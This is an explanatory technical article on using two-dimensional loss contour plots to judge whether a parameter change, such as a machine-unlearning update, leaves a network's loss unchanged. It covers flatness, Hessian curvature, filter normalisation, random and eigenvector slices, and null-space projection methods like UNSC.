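# Loss contour plots as a test of whether a parameter change leaves a trained network's loss unchanged

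## Loss surfaces, flat directions and the aim of unlearning

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Engineers often want to change these numbers afterwards, for instance to shrink the network or to make it forget particular data, which is the aim of a field called machine unlearning. Such changes may make the network worse at what it already does well, and a loss contour plot is one way to check. It shows how the network's error varies as the parameters move along two chosen directions, much as a hiking map shows height. Where the error stays level, the change appears not to harm the network's performance.

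### The loss and its surface

Write θ for the full list of parameters. For a single example, the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's prediction is. For a dataset of m examples, with inputs xᵢ and correct labels yᵢ, it is the average of those numbers, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write as

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

A network's loss surface gives the loss at every setting of its parameters. If a network had only two parameters, one could plot the surface as a height above a plane. Real networks have thousands to billions of parameters, so nobody can draw the whole surface, but the definition is the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the surface for a given network design and a given sample of data, so a different dataset gives a different surface over the same parameters.

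Unlearning involves at least two datasets. The retained data are the examples whose handling the network should preserve, and the forget data are the examples whose influence it should lose. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, with squared error as its loss. The retained data are one example with inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 1, and the forget data are one example with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 3. The weights (1, 2) fit both perfectly. The retained loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂, so changing w₂ alone by any amount leaves it at zero. The forget loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², and changing w₂ alone by one unit raises it from 0 to 1.

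Full-size models show something similar. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, describe the retained and forget data as giving "two distinct loss landscapes". They moved language models in a straight line from their original parameters to their parameters after unlearning, and scores on the two sets changed in clearly different ways. A model could behave almost like the original for much of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular stretches. *CoUn* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, states that training on retained data tends to end in flat regions of the retained surface, but that the forget surface is not guaranteed to be flat there too.

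### What "flat" can mean

Let Δ be a proposed change to the parameters, with one entry for each of them. Near the starting point, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

L(θ) is the loss before the change. The gradient ∇L(θ) contains the slope of the loss in each parameter, and its product with Δ is the change in loss if the surface were a tilted plane. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters change. A direction is a vector that sets the proportions in which the parameters change. For a direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature along v, and over a step of size t this curvature contributes ½t²·vᵀHv to the change in loss. The approximation omits terms that grow with the cube of the step or faster.

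The effect of curvature on the loss depends heavily on step size. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a paper on unlearning, cites evidence that the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the curvatures along its principal directions) typically stay below 200 for networks on standard image datasets. It argues that the second-order term is negligible for one small training step if one recomputes the approximation at every step. With a curvature of 200, this term adds 0.01 to the loss for a step of length 0.01, and would add 100 for a step of length 1 if the approximation still held that far out, which it may well not. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the second-order expansion is valid only locally and that deletions can change the Hessian sharply.

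A direction is flat to first order if the gradient term is zero along it. This condition is weak because the gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so every direction meets it there, including the one in which the loss rises fastest. In the two-weight model, w₁ is flat to first order at (1, 2) even though the retained prediction depends only on w₁.

Unlearning methods still rely on this weak condition. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UNSC, which confines its weight changes to a "null space" computed from the retained data. The proof that the loss on this data barely changes shows that the gradient term vanishes, then drops the remaining terms on the grounds that the weight change should be small. *SUV* (2025), a method for removing copyrighted text from language models, also designs part of its update to nearly cancel the gradient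 term, but its analysis keeps the curvature term and assumes an upper bound on the Hessian.

Flatness to second order also requires zero curvature along the direction. Trained networks have many directions that come close. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. Even zero curvature doesn't make the loss constant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) models the loss near a minimum as growing like a power of the distance moved. An exponent of 2 is ordinary curvature. With a higher exponent, the quadratic term is zero and a Hessian measurement picks up only noise, but the loss still rises. If it rises as the fourth power, for example, it is 0.0001 at distance 0.1 and 16 at distance 2.

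Curvature can also be negative, meaning that the slope becomes more steeply downhill as one moves along, and whether it is negative depends on the data. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on a small set of Wikipedia text and found very large negative eigenvalues. The model was therefore not at a minimum of the loss on that text, though it could still have been at one on its training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a reason to expect this dependence on the data, at least for squared error. With that loss, the Hessian is the sum of a part that is never negative and a part proportional to the prediction errors, so poorly fitted data leave more room for negative curvature.

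The strongest condition is exact flatness, where the loss is the same at every point along the direction, over some range or without limit. The loss on the retained example is exactly flat along the weight w₂, because the input that w₂ multiplies is always zero there. Researchers can rarely prove exact flatness for a large network, so they settle for a direction along which a stated loss, on stated data, stays nearly constant over a stated distance. When someone identifies a "flat direction" from a plot, the term usually has to be read in this weaker sense.

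Li and colleagues recount that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined flatness by the size of the connected region around a minimum where the training loss stays low, while Keskar and colleagues characterised it by Hessian eigenvalues. A contour plot is closer to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. It shows the actual loss at each plotted point, so it does not depend on a Taylor approximation. But it covers only two directions out of thousands or more, and only the data over which the loss was averaged.

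### What unlearning tries to achieve

Interest in unlearning comes largely from privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company may already have trained a network on that data. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes machine unlearning as removing the influence of particular training samples from a trained model while keeping as much of its original performance as possible. Exact unlearning must produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on only the retained data. Approximate unlearning has to produce a model whose behaviour or parameters are close to those of the retrained model.

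Both versions use the same standard, a model retrained from scratch without the forget data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that the literature widely regards this as the gold standard. Retraining after every deletion request usually takes too much compute, so people look for a change Δ that takes less. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, note that the standard suits the removal of individual samples better than the removal of a concept, since a model can still learn a concept when any one example of it is left out.

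Whether a successful unlearning method makes the network fail on the forget data depends on which data are deleted. When Chen and colleagues retrained image classifiers without any examples of certain classes, accuracy on those classes was 0% on all four datasets they used. But if the forget data are a random sample of the training set, the retrained model's expected loss on them equals its expected loss on fresh examples from the same source, as Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* A good classifier will therefore still get most of them right, and a method that drives accuracy on them to zero has moved the network away from the retrained model.

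Wu and colleagues also work out how the retained and forget surfaces fit together at the starting point. Let R(θ) and F(θ) be the average losses on the retained and forget data, and let ρ be the forget data's share of the whole. If training has reached a point where the gradient of the full loss is zero, then

(1 − ρ)∇R + ρ∇F = 0.

At a critical point of the full training loss, where its gradient is zero, the gradients of the retained loss and the forget loss point in opposite directions or both vanish. If a tenth of the data is to be forgotten, the retained gradient is minus one ninth of the forget gradient. A direction with no slope on the retained surface therefore has no slope on the forget surface either, so any forgetting along it has to come from curvature or higher-order terms. Real training stops short of an exact critical point, so the relation holds only approximately in practice.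 Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, note this for the endpoint of training in a classifier with 410,880 parameters.

The same analysis estimates where retraining would take the parameters. If the retrained model lies nearby in the same valley, the displacement is approximately

ρ/(1 − ρ) · H_R⁻¹∇F,

where H_R is the Hessian of the retained loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H_R amounts to dividing by curvature, so for a given forget gradient, retraining moves the parameters furthest where the retained surface curves least. This seems to me­rit some optimism about looking for forgetting in nearly flat directions. The formula needs an invertible Hessian, though, and the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues makes that assumption doubtful for exactly the directions in question.

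Most unlearning methods do not reproduce the retrained model. A common failure is over-unlearning, in which the attempt to forget some data damages performance on the retained data. Chen and colleagues measured a severe case on photographs of house numbers. An existing method called SalUn cut accuracy on the deleted class from 91.3% to 3.56%, but accuracy on the remaining classes also fell, from 95.52% to 78.81%.

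An average can hide such damage. Ha and colleagues found that many methods kept high overall accuracy but did noticeably worse on the retained examples most similar to the deleted class. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, also found that damage was concentrated near the forget data, and they measured it against the retrained model instead of the original. This baseline seems right for unlearning, because deleting data can legitimately change some other predictions, and a method shouldn't be penalised for changes that retraining would also produce.

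### What someone might conclude from level contours

Suppose, then, that someone proposes a weight change for unlearning. They take the trained network, vary the parameters along the proposed direction and along some other direction for comparison, and plot the average loss on retained data. The loss climbs along the comparison axis and stays level along the proposed one. Chen and colleagues published a plot of this kind in support of UNSC. A reader might take such a picture as support for any of these claims:

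- The change is harmless, meaning that the network handles everything it should still handle as well as before.
- The parameters involved are redundant, meaning that the network has no use for what they encode. *HessFormer* (2025), which presents software for computing Hessian spectra of large models, reads clusters of near-zero eigenvalues in this spirit, as signs of flat directions and "compression opportunities".
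- The network has forgotten the data, meaning that the change has removed the influence of the forget examples.

In the two-weight model, moving w₂ has no effect on the retained loss. But w₂ is not redundant, since without it the model answers 1 instead of 3 on the forget example. Whether the model has forgotten that example depends on how far w₂ moves. Retraining from zero weights on the retained example alone ends at (1, 0), where the forget loss is 4. Stopping at (1, 1.9) leaves a forget loss of only 0.01. The retained loss is zero at both points.

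## How a two-dimensional slice of the loss is drawn

A contour plot of this kind starts from a function that Li and colleagues write as

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).

Here θ* is the parameter setting at the centre of the plot, usually the trained network. δ and η are two directions in parameter space, and α and β set how far to move along them. Each point (α, β) is a complete network, and its height on the plot is that network's loss. Many papers call the result a projection, but Doknic and Möller (2022), in *FuNNscope*, prefer "slice", because the plot shows only the losses at points on one plane, much as an MRI image shows densities on one plane through a brain.

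A plane can contain a flat direction even when neither of its axes is flat. In the two-weight model, the retained loss is (w₁ − 1)². If δ changes only w₁ and η changes only w₂, then f = α² around the trained setting, and the contours are straight lines parallel to the β axis. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees within the same plane gives f = (α + β)²/2. The loss then rises along both axes but stays constant along the diagonal α = −β.

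### From two directions to a set of contours

Once they have two directions, researchers usually make them perpendicular. The standard method, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, subtracts from η the part that lies along δ:

η ← η − (⟨η, δ⟩ / ⟨δ, δ⟩) δ,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Without this step, the plot distorts shapes. A perfectly round bowl, drawn on square axes from unit directions 60 degrees apart, becomes α² + β² + αβ, which has elliptical contours. Random directions hardly need the correction. By a formula that Li and colleagues quote, the typical cosine between two random directions is √(2/(πn)) for n parameters, or about 0.0009 for a network with 855,770 of them. Deliberately chosen directions can overlap much more, and then the order of subtraction matters. If δ is supposed to be harmless and η is only there for comparison, one should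 adjust η, since subtracting part of η from δ could mix harmful changes into it.

The length of a direction determines how far the parameters move at α = 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on networks built from logic gates, draws each entry from a normal distribution, scales the vector to length one and plots α and β from −1 to 1. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) also uses length one but perturbs a single layer and plots from −20 to 19. Without scaling, a standard normal direction over 855,770 parameters has a length of about 925. Two plots whose axes both run from −1 to 1 may therefore cover very different distances.

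The next step is to compute the loss on a grid. Li and colleagues used 51 values of each coordinate by default, which makes 2,601 networks that must each process the whole dataset. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, that is about 130 million image evaluations. They report that this takes about an hour for ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on a workstation with four graphics processors. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues measured how the time grows with resolution in *GradVis* (2019). With a 32-layer network and only two batches of 256 images, they needed 13 seconds for 10 points per axis, 320 seconds for 50 and 1,890 seconds for 100. The grid points don't depend on one another, so extra processors can shorten the computation a lot.

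Using fewer examples also saves time. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* evaluates 1,600 grid points on the same 1,024 training images. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) also fixes its batch, so that any variation in the loss comes from the parameters alone. But the plot then shows the loss surface for that batch only. If an unlearning update harms only a few kinds of retained example, a small sample may contain none of them.

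Finally, plotting software interpolates between grid points to draw lines of equal loss. Both the grid and the choice of contour levels can make the loss look flatter than it is. With 51 points between −1 and 1, neighbouring points are 0.04 apart, and a narrower dip or ridge can fall between them. Li and colleagues compare networks by the contour at a loss of 0.1, but their ResNet-56 finished training at 0.004, so its loss can grow 25-fold before it reaches that contour. A region without contour lines is evidence of a constant loss only if the reader knows the spacing of the levels, and the loss values themselves would be better evidence.

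Batch normalisation, a component of many image classifiers, complicates these plots. It shifts and rescales signals inside the network, and after training it uses means and variances recorded during training. Li and colleagues leave its parameters unchanged when they plot along random directions. When they plot the line between two trained networks, they vary the recorded means and variances too, because otherwise the ends of the line would not reproduce the two networks' actual losses. If the recorded values stay fixed, some of the rise in a plot may come from values that no longer suit the changed weights. Recomputing them at each grid point would give a different plot.

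### What question each choice of direction answers

Random directions show how the loss responds to an unspecific disturbance. The results seem fairly repeatable. Li and colleagues tried ten random directions on a nine-layer classifier and got curves of nearly the same shape. For a 56-layer network without skip connections (links that let signals bypass layers), plots on different random planes differed visibly, but all looked chaotic.

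A random direction, however, is a poor guide to the effect of any particular parameter change, because the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular. When Li and colleagues tried to plot the path a network takes during training, random planes captured almost none of the movement, although two well-chosen dimensions captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. An unlearning update is also a particular change, so a wide basin in a random slice is weak evidence that the update is safe.

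Hessian eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are suited to showing how much damage a small parameter change can do at worst. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) plots the loss along the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, on the grounds that random directions often miss the sharpest changes. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) also uses eigenvectors, because random planes may not be informative about the course of training.

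To see how the loss changes between two known models, one can use their difference, δ = θ′ − θ, as the direction. The first model is then at α = 0 and the second at α = 1. For unlearning, the obvious pair is the model before and after the update, which is the line that Cheng and Amiri followed in language models. This slice contains the actual update. One should not rescale the direction, because α = 1 would then no longer be the unlearned model.

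Three models determine a plane, and plotting the loss on it can show whether they share a region of low loss or have ridges between them. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews an earlier example in which the plane passes through a random initialisation and the solutions found by two optimisers. In unlearning, the three models could be the original, unlearned and retrained ones.

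A ridge between the unlearned and retrained models would be hard to interpret, because retraining from a new random start could end far away in parameter space with nearly the same behaviour. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a simple network's output is a sum over its hidden neurons, so reordering them changes the parameters but not the function. Marking a fourth model on the plane could also mislead. *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the nearest point on the plane only approximates that model, so its true loss may differ from the plotted loss.

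Lastly, one can plot a direction that has been calculated to be harmless, such as one from the null space of the retained data. The plot then tests whether the loss stays level on the data used and over the distance plotted. A level loss supports the calculation but doesn't show how common such directions are, because this one was chosen to be flat.

### Why the same function can look sharp or flat

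The size of a network's weights affects how sharp its loss looks, which makes slices of different networks hard to compare. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights and additive constants in one layer of such a network by 10, and dividing the weights in the next layer by 10, leaves the output the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used such rescalings to make several measures of flatness much smaller without changing the function the network computes.

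A toy model from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows the effect. The model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Suppose the input and the correct answer are both 1, so the squared loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. Adding 1 to w₂ raises the loss to 1 at the first setting and to 100 at the second. Adding 1 to w₁ instead raises the loss to 1 at the first setting and only to 0.01 at the second.

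All settings with w₁w₂ = 1 have zero loss, but they form a curve, while a slice is straight. Moving from (1, 1) by t along (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve, gives a loss of t⁴. The slice therefore looks nearly flat around the starting point and then rises, even though the loss stays exactly zero along the curve through that point. Straight slices can thus miss some parameter changes that leave a network's loss unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how symmetries like the one behind this curve shape the sets of parameters with equal loss in real networks.

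Li and colleagues showed that weight size can make these plots very misleading. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 twice, using batches of 128 examples per update and then batches of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the large-batch solution looked much flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network did better on test images both times.

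The reversal comes from the size of the weights. In a fixed number of passes through the data, batches of 128 give roughly 60 times as many updates as batches of 8,192. The extra updates left the small-batch network with larger weights when there was no weight decay, and with smaller weights when there was, because the penalty shrinks the weights at each update. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's output, so the size of the weights did not affect what the network computed. But a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more, so the network with smaller weights looked sharper.

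Their remedy is filter normalisation, which gives each part of a direction the same length as the weights it will change:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖.

A filter is a group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer or the output of one neuron in a fully connected layer. Here θᵢⱼ contains the weights of filter j in layer i, dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In the toy model each filter has one weight, so a step of α along w₂ multiplies that weight by 1 + α. The loss after this step is α² whether it starts from (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so the spurious difference disappears.

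With this correction, Li and colleagues found only subtle differences between their VGG-9 solutions. Large batches gave slightly sharper minima, and sharper minima had higher test error. Matching lengths layer by layer worked less well, and in one case the flatter-looking network had the higher error.

Filter normalisation handles the rescaling of whole layers, but not the wider symmetry described in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, in which each neuron has its own factor. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. Each outgoing weight belongs to a filter in the next layer that also contains weights from other neurons. Suppose that one such filter is (1, 1), and that the direction's part for it is also (1, 1). Dividing the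 first weight by 10 makes the filter (0.1, 1) and the normalised direction about (0.71, 0.71). A step of α = 1 now changes the first weight by about seven times its own size, rather than by exactly its own size, so the slice is different even though the function is the same.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, allow still more changes to the weights that leave the output the same. Their attention layers use the product of two weight matrices to compute how strongly each word affects every other word. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) notes that multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix M, and the other by its inverse, doesn't change the result. M can mix weights as well as stretch them, and matching lengths can't undo the mixing. Scale also causes problems in training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled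 pairs of transformer weights by factors that grew exponentially with depth, without changing the function, and found that standard optimisers still depend on the choice of scale. Rebalancing the weights brought the quality of later predictions back almost to its usual level.

### Filter normalisation and null-space directions

Normalising a direction in the null space of the retained data does not make it harmful. For UNSC, Chen and colleagues define the null space of a matrix A as all vectors v for which Av = 0. Let each row of A be an input that a retained example sends to a layer, and let v be a change to one neuron's weights. On an input x, the change shifts the neuron's output by v·x. If Av = 0, that shift is zero for every retained input, and it stays zero when v is rescaled.

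Filter normalisation replaces v with cv, where c is a single positive number, and A(cv) = c·Av = 0. A change to the whole layer is a matrix with one such v in each row. Every row may receive a different c, but each stays orthogonal to the retained inputs, so the whole change stays in the null space. The same holds for a convolutional layer if x is the patch of the input that the filter covers. (A row of zeros has no length to normalise and should just stay zero.)

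The argument works only because all the weights in a filter get the same factor. For example, the change (1, −1) is orthogonal to the input (1, 1), but doubling only its first entry gives (2, −1), which is not. A computed null space is also often approximate, so Av is small but not zero, and a large c makes this error larger. Using different factors for different filters changes the proportions of the update, so the normalised direction is generally not the one that the unlearning method would apply. Even if the normalised direction is harmless, it can be the wrong one to plot for showing what the actual update did.

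### What a random slice averages away

Random slices have another limitation, even when their scale is right. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, worked out how the curvature in such a slice relates to the curvature of the full surface. Suppose that the entries of η are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The curvature along η, measured in units of its coordinate, is

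ηᵀHη = Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ ηᵢηⱼ.

On average, ηᵢηⱼ is 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are equal. The expected curvature is therefore Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ, the trace of the Hessian, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The same holds for δ, and the expected mixed term between the two axes is zero. For directions of length one, the expected curvature is the trace divided by the number of parameters, which is the mean eigenvalue.

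At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so the Hessian's positive and negative eigenvalues offset each other in a sum. Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested artificial losses whose curvatures were all 1 or −1, apart from a single zero. With 500 rising and 500 falling directions, the trace is zero, and about 30% of random slices did not look like a saddle. With 1,000 rising and 800 falling directions, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices looked like a saddle, and nearly all the others looked like a minimum. The 2022 paper's formula for this Hessian lists 900 falling directions, but the loss it defines has 800, as the later chapter correctly states. A normal approximation suggests that with 1,000 rising and 900 falling directions, about 19% of random slices would look like a saddle and most would still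 look like a minimum.

Filter normalisation scales each filter's part of the trace according to the size and number of the filter's weights, but positive and negative curvatures still offset each other. When Böttcher and Wheeler plotted the loss of a trained ResNet-56 along filter-normalised random directions, the network appeared to be at a minimum. Its smallest and largest Hessian eigenvalues were −16.4 and 5,007.9, so it was at a saddle.

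Böttcher and Wheeler propose making such saddles visible by slicing along the Hessian eigenvectors with the most negative and most positive eigenvalues. Storing the Hessian of a large network is impractical, but they only need its product with a vector v, which they get by differentiating (∇L)ᵀv. An iterative method uses these products to find λ₁, the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. They then subtract λ₁v from each product and run the method again. This gives the eigenvalue at the opposite end of the spectrum minus λ₁, so they add λ₁ back.

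In DenseNet-121, an image classifier with about seven million parameters, this approach found eigenvalues of −109.1 and 1,937.5. Moving in the direction of negative curvature reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre, a drop that random slices had not revealed. The loss on test images was high at that point, so moving there did not produce a better classifier.

Li and colleagues checked for hidden negative curvature by computing the extreme eigenvalues across their plots. They found that regions that looked convex, or bowl-shaped, had only insignificant negative eigenvalues. For their DenseNet, these stayed below 1% of the largest positive eigenvalue over much of the plot. Böttcher and Wheeler measured ratios of 0.3% for ResNet-56 and 5.6% for DenseNet-121. Part of the disagreement seems to be about how much negative curvature one can ignore, and a tenfold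 drop in training loss is a reason not to ignore 5.6%. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in random slices to judge how well a network will do on new data. The correlation Li and colleagues observed may still be useful, but it doesn't make the slice an accurate picture of the surface.

Opposite curvatures can also cancel along a direction. The surface x² − y² is level along the diagonal x = y, but it slopes across that line everywhere except at the centre. At a minimum, there are no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones, so zero curvature along a line is stronger evidence of flatness. A level contour is therefore more convincing if the researchers have also ruled out negative curvature at the centre.

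Extreme eigenvectors describe curvature only at the centre of the slice, and Böttcher and Wheeler acknowledge that rewriting the same network with different parameters can change the curvatures. These eigenvectors also show the worst case, so a slice along them can be steep even when an update in some other direction is harmless.

*Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that samples the loss along two to five leading Hessian eigenvectors and analyses which low-loss regions connect. In some networks trained to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions, regions that looked separate in three dimensions belonged to a single valley in five, because the smaller slice had left out the paths around the apparent barriers. Where one eigenvalue dominated, extra dimensions made little difference. Adding dimensions doesn't change the loss at points already plotted, so a line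 that is level in two dimensions stays level in five, but it can change the interpretation of the surrounding hills and valleys.

The same researchers found that a loss surface can become more curved while becoming less rough overall. Between 20,000 and 40,000 training steps of a language model, the Hessian trace rose tenfold, from 534 to 5,413, while their measure of roughness fell by 40%. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that loss slices and curvature summaries measure related but different properties, which is a reason to report both.

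Adding dimensions takes much more computation. On one graphics processor, Chen, Hadler and colleagues needed 73 seconds to compute a two-dimensional landscape and 927 seconds for a three-dimensional one. The language-model experiment used 11 points per axis, or 121 points in two dimensions, and the same spacing in five dimensions would require 161,051. Researchers who add directions usually have to space the points more widely, and may then miss fine structure that a dense two-dimensional grid would show.

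## How directions meant to leave the loss unchanged are computed

Researchers compute null-space directions without measuring the loss. They pass retained examples through the trained network, record the inputs to each layer, and look for weight changes that give zero when applied to those inputs. How much the loss changes along these directions depends on how well the recorded inputs represent the retained data and how close to zero the method requires the results to be.

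### Why a layer's gradient lies in the span of its inputs

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input r by a weight matrix W to give z = Wr, and that the rest of the network turns z into a loss ℓ. The weight in row j and column k affects the loss only through zⱼ, where it multiplies rₖ. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂Wⱼₖ = (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) · rₖ.

In matrix form this is ∇ℓ = δrᵀ, where δ lists the slopes ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ. Each row of W contains one neuron's weights, so the gradient for neuron j is the layer's input r multiplied by δⱼ. Chen and colleagues derive this for a neuron that chooses between two classes, where δⱼ is the predicted probability minus the correct label. Later layers and other loss functions change δ, but each neuron's gradient is still a multiple of r.

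The gradient for a batch of examples is an average of such products. Each neuron's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and the span of the inputs is the set of all such sums. In a convolutional layer, a filter's gradient is likewise a weighted sum of the patches it covers.

A forget example's input to a layer can be split into a part inside the span of the retained inputs and a part perpendicular to it. A weight change that gives zero on all retained inputs also gives zero on the part inside the span, so it can affect the layer's output only through the perpendicular part. If the perpendicular part is zero, no such change to that layer's weights can alter the layer's output for that input.

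### UNSC's procedure

UNSC begins with 256 randomly chosen examples of each class. Chen and colleagues pass them through the trained network and, at each layer, place the inputs from one class side by side as the columns of a matrix R. A singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as

R = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's input space. The diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, and the square of each one is the sum of the sampled inputs' squared components along the corresponding column of U. The class's inputs therefore lie mostly in the span of the leading columns.

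To forget class c, the method places the directions from all the other classes side by side in one matrix and decomposes that matrix too. It keeps enough leading directions for their squared singular values to make up a chosen share of the total. Chen and colleagues found a share above 0.97 good enough. With the kept directions as the columns of S, the projector is

P = I − SSᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by SSᵀ gives its part inside the kept subspace, so multiplying by P leaves the rest. Each unlearning step changes a neuron's weights w by

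w ← w − ηP∇ℓ,

where η is the learning rate. The loss ℓ comes from a forget example with a substitute label, the remaining class that the original model considers most likely. Projection doesn't turn the step against this loss. To first order the loss falls by η‖P∇ℓ‖², which is never negative and is zero only if nothing of the gradient survives.

The second decomposition, which merges the classes, works on directions of length one, so it ignores how large each class's inputs are along them. Each direction counts towards the squared total once for every class that shares it. If each of nine classes contributes 20 directions, the total is 180, and a cut-off of 0.97 allows 5.4 of that total to be discarded. The method could then drop five directions that matter to only one class, however large that class's inputs are along them.

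The projector for class c also protects only the other classes. This suits deleting a whole class, which Chen and colleagues tested. If someone deleted only some examples of class c, the projector would not protect the remaining examples, even though they are retained data.

For example, suppose a model with three weights predicts w·x, uses squared error as its loss, and has trained weights w = (1, 2, 1). The retained inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with correct answers 1 and 2. The forget input is (1, 1, 2), with correct answer 5. The model fits all three exactly. The retained inputs are already perpendicular and have length one, so they can serve as the columns of S. Multiplying a vector by P then sets its first two entries to zero and keeps the third.

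Suppose the target output on the forget input is 3, which a model trained from zero weights on the retained examples alone would give. The gradient is 2(5 − 3)·(1, 1, 2) = (4, 4, 8), and P projects it to (0, 0, 8). One step with η = 1/8 gives the weights (1, 2, 0), which output 3 on the forget input and still fit both retained examples. Without the projector, a step with η = 1/12 also gives 3 on the forget input, but it changes the weights to (2/3, 5/3, 1/3), which makes the outputs on both retained examples wrong by 1/3.

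In a contour plot where α is the distance moved along (0, 0, 1) and β the distance along (1, 0, 0), the weights are (1 + β, 2, 1 + α). The average retained loss is β²/2, so its contours run parallel to the α axis. The forget loss, measured against the original answer of 5, is (β + 2α)², which rises along both axes.

### Origins in continual learning

UNSC's projector comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. The earlier tasks correspond to the retained data in unlearning, and the gradient that needs restricting comes from the new task.

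Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) developed a method close to UNSC's in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, they pass 100 to 300 training examples through the network, decompose the inputs to each layer and store enough of the leading directions to capture between 95% and 100% of the inputs' squared size. Unlike UNSC's second cut-off, this one takes account of how large the inputs are along each direction. While the network learns the next task, they subtract the part of each gradient that lies along the stored directions.

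An earlier method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, stored gradients from old tasks. The method of Saha and colleagues stores directions computed from those tasks' inputs. In their comparison on ten tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, their method used about 400 times less memory and reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for Orthogonal Gradient Descent.

A null space can run out, as it did in the same experiment. In the run for which Saha and colleagues list the counts, the first task took up 60 of the 100 input dimensions of the network's second layer, and the first six tasks took up all of them. The method could then no longer change that layer. Unlearning has the same limit, because more varied retained data leave fewer directions in which the parameters can change to make the network forget.

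Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, found a way to use every training example instead of a sample. Let X be a matrix with one retained input in each of its n rows. They replace it with

C = XᵀX/n,

which they call the uncentred covariance. For any weight change v, vᵀCv = ‖Xv‖²/n, so Cv is zero exactly when v gives zero on every row of X. The two matrices therefore have the same null space. But the size of C depends only on the number of inputs to the layer, so the researchers can add examples to it one batch at a time and discard them afterwards.

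### First-order and exact invariance

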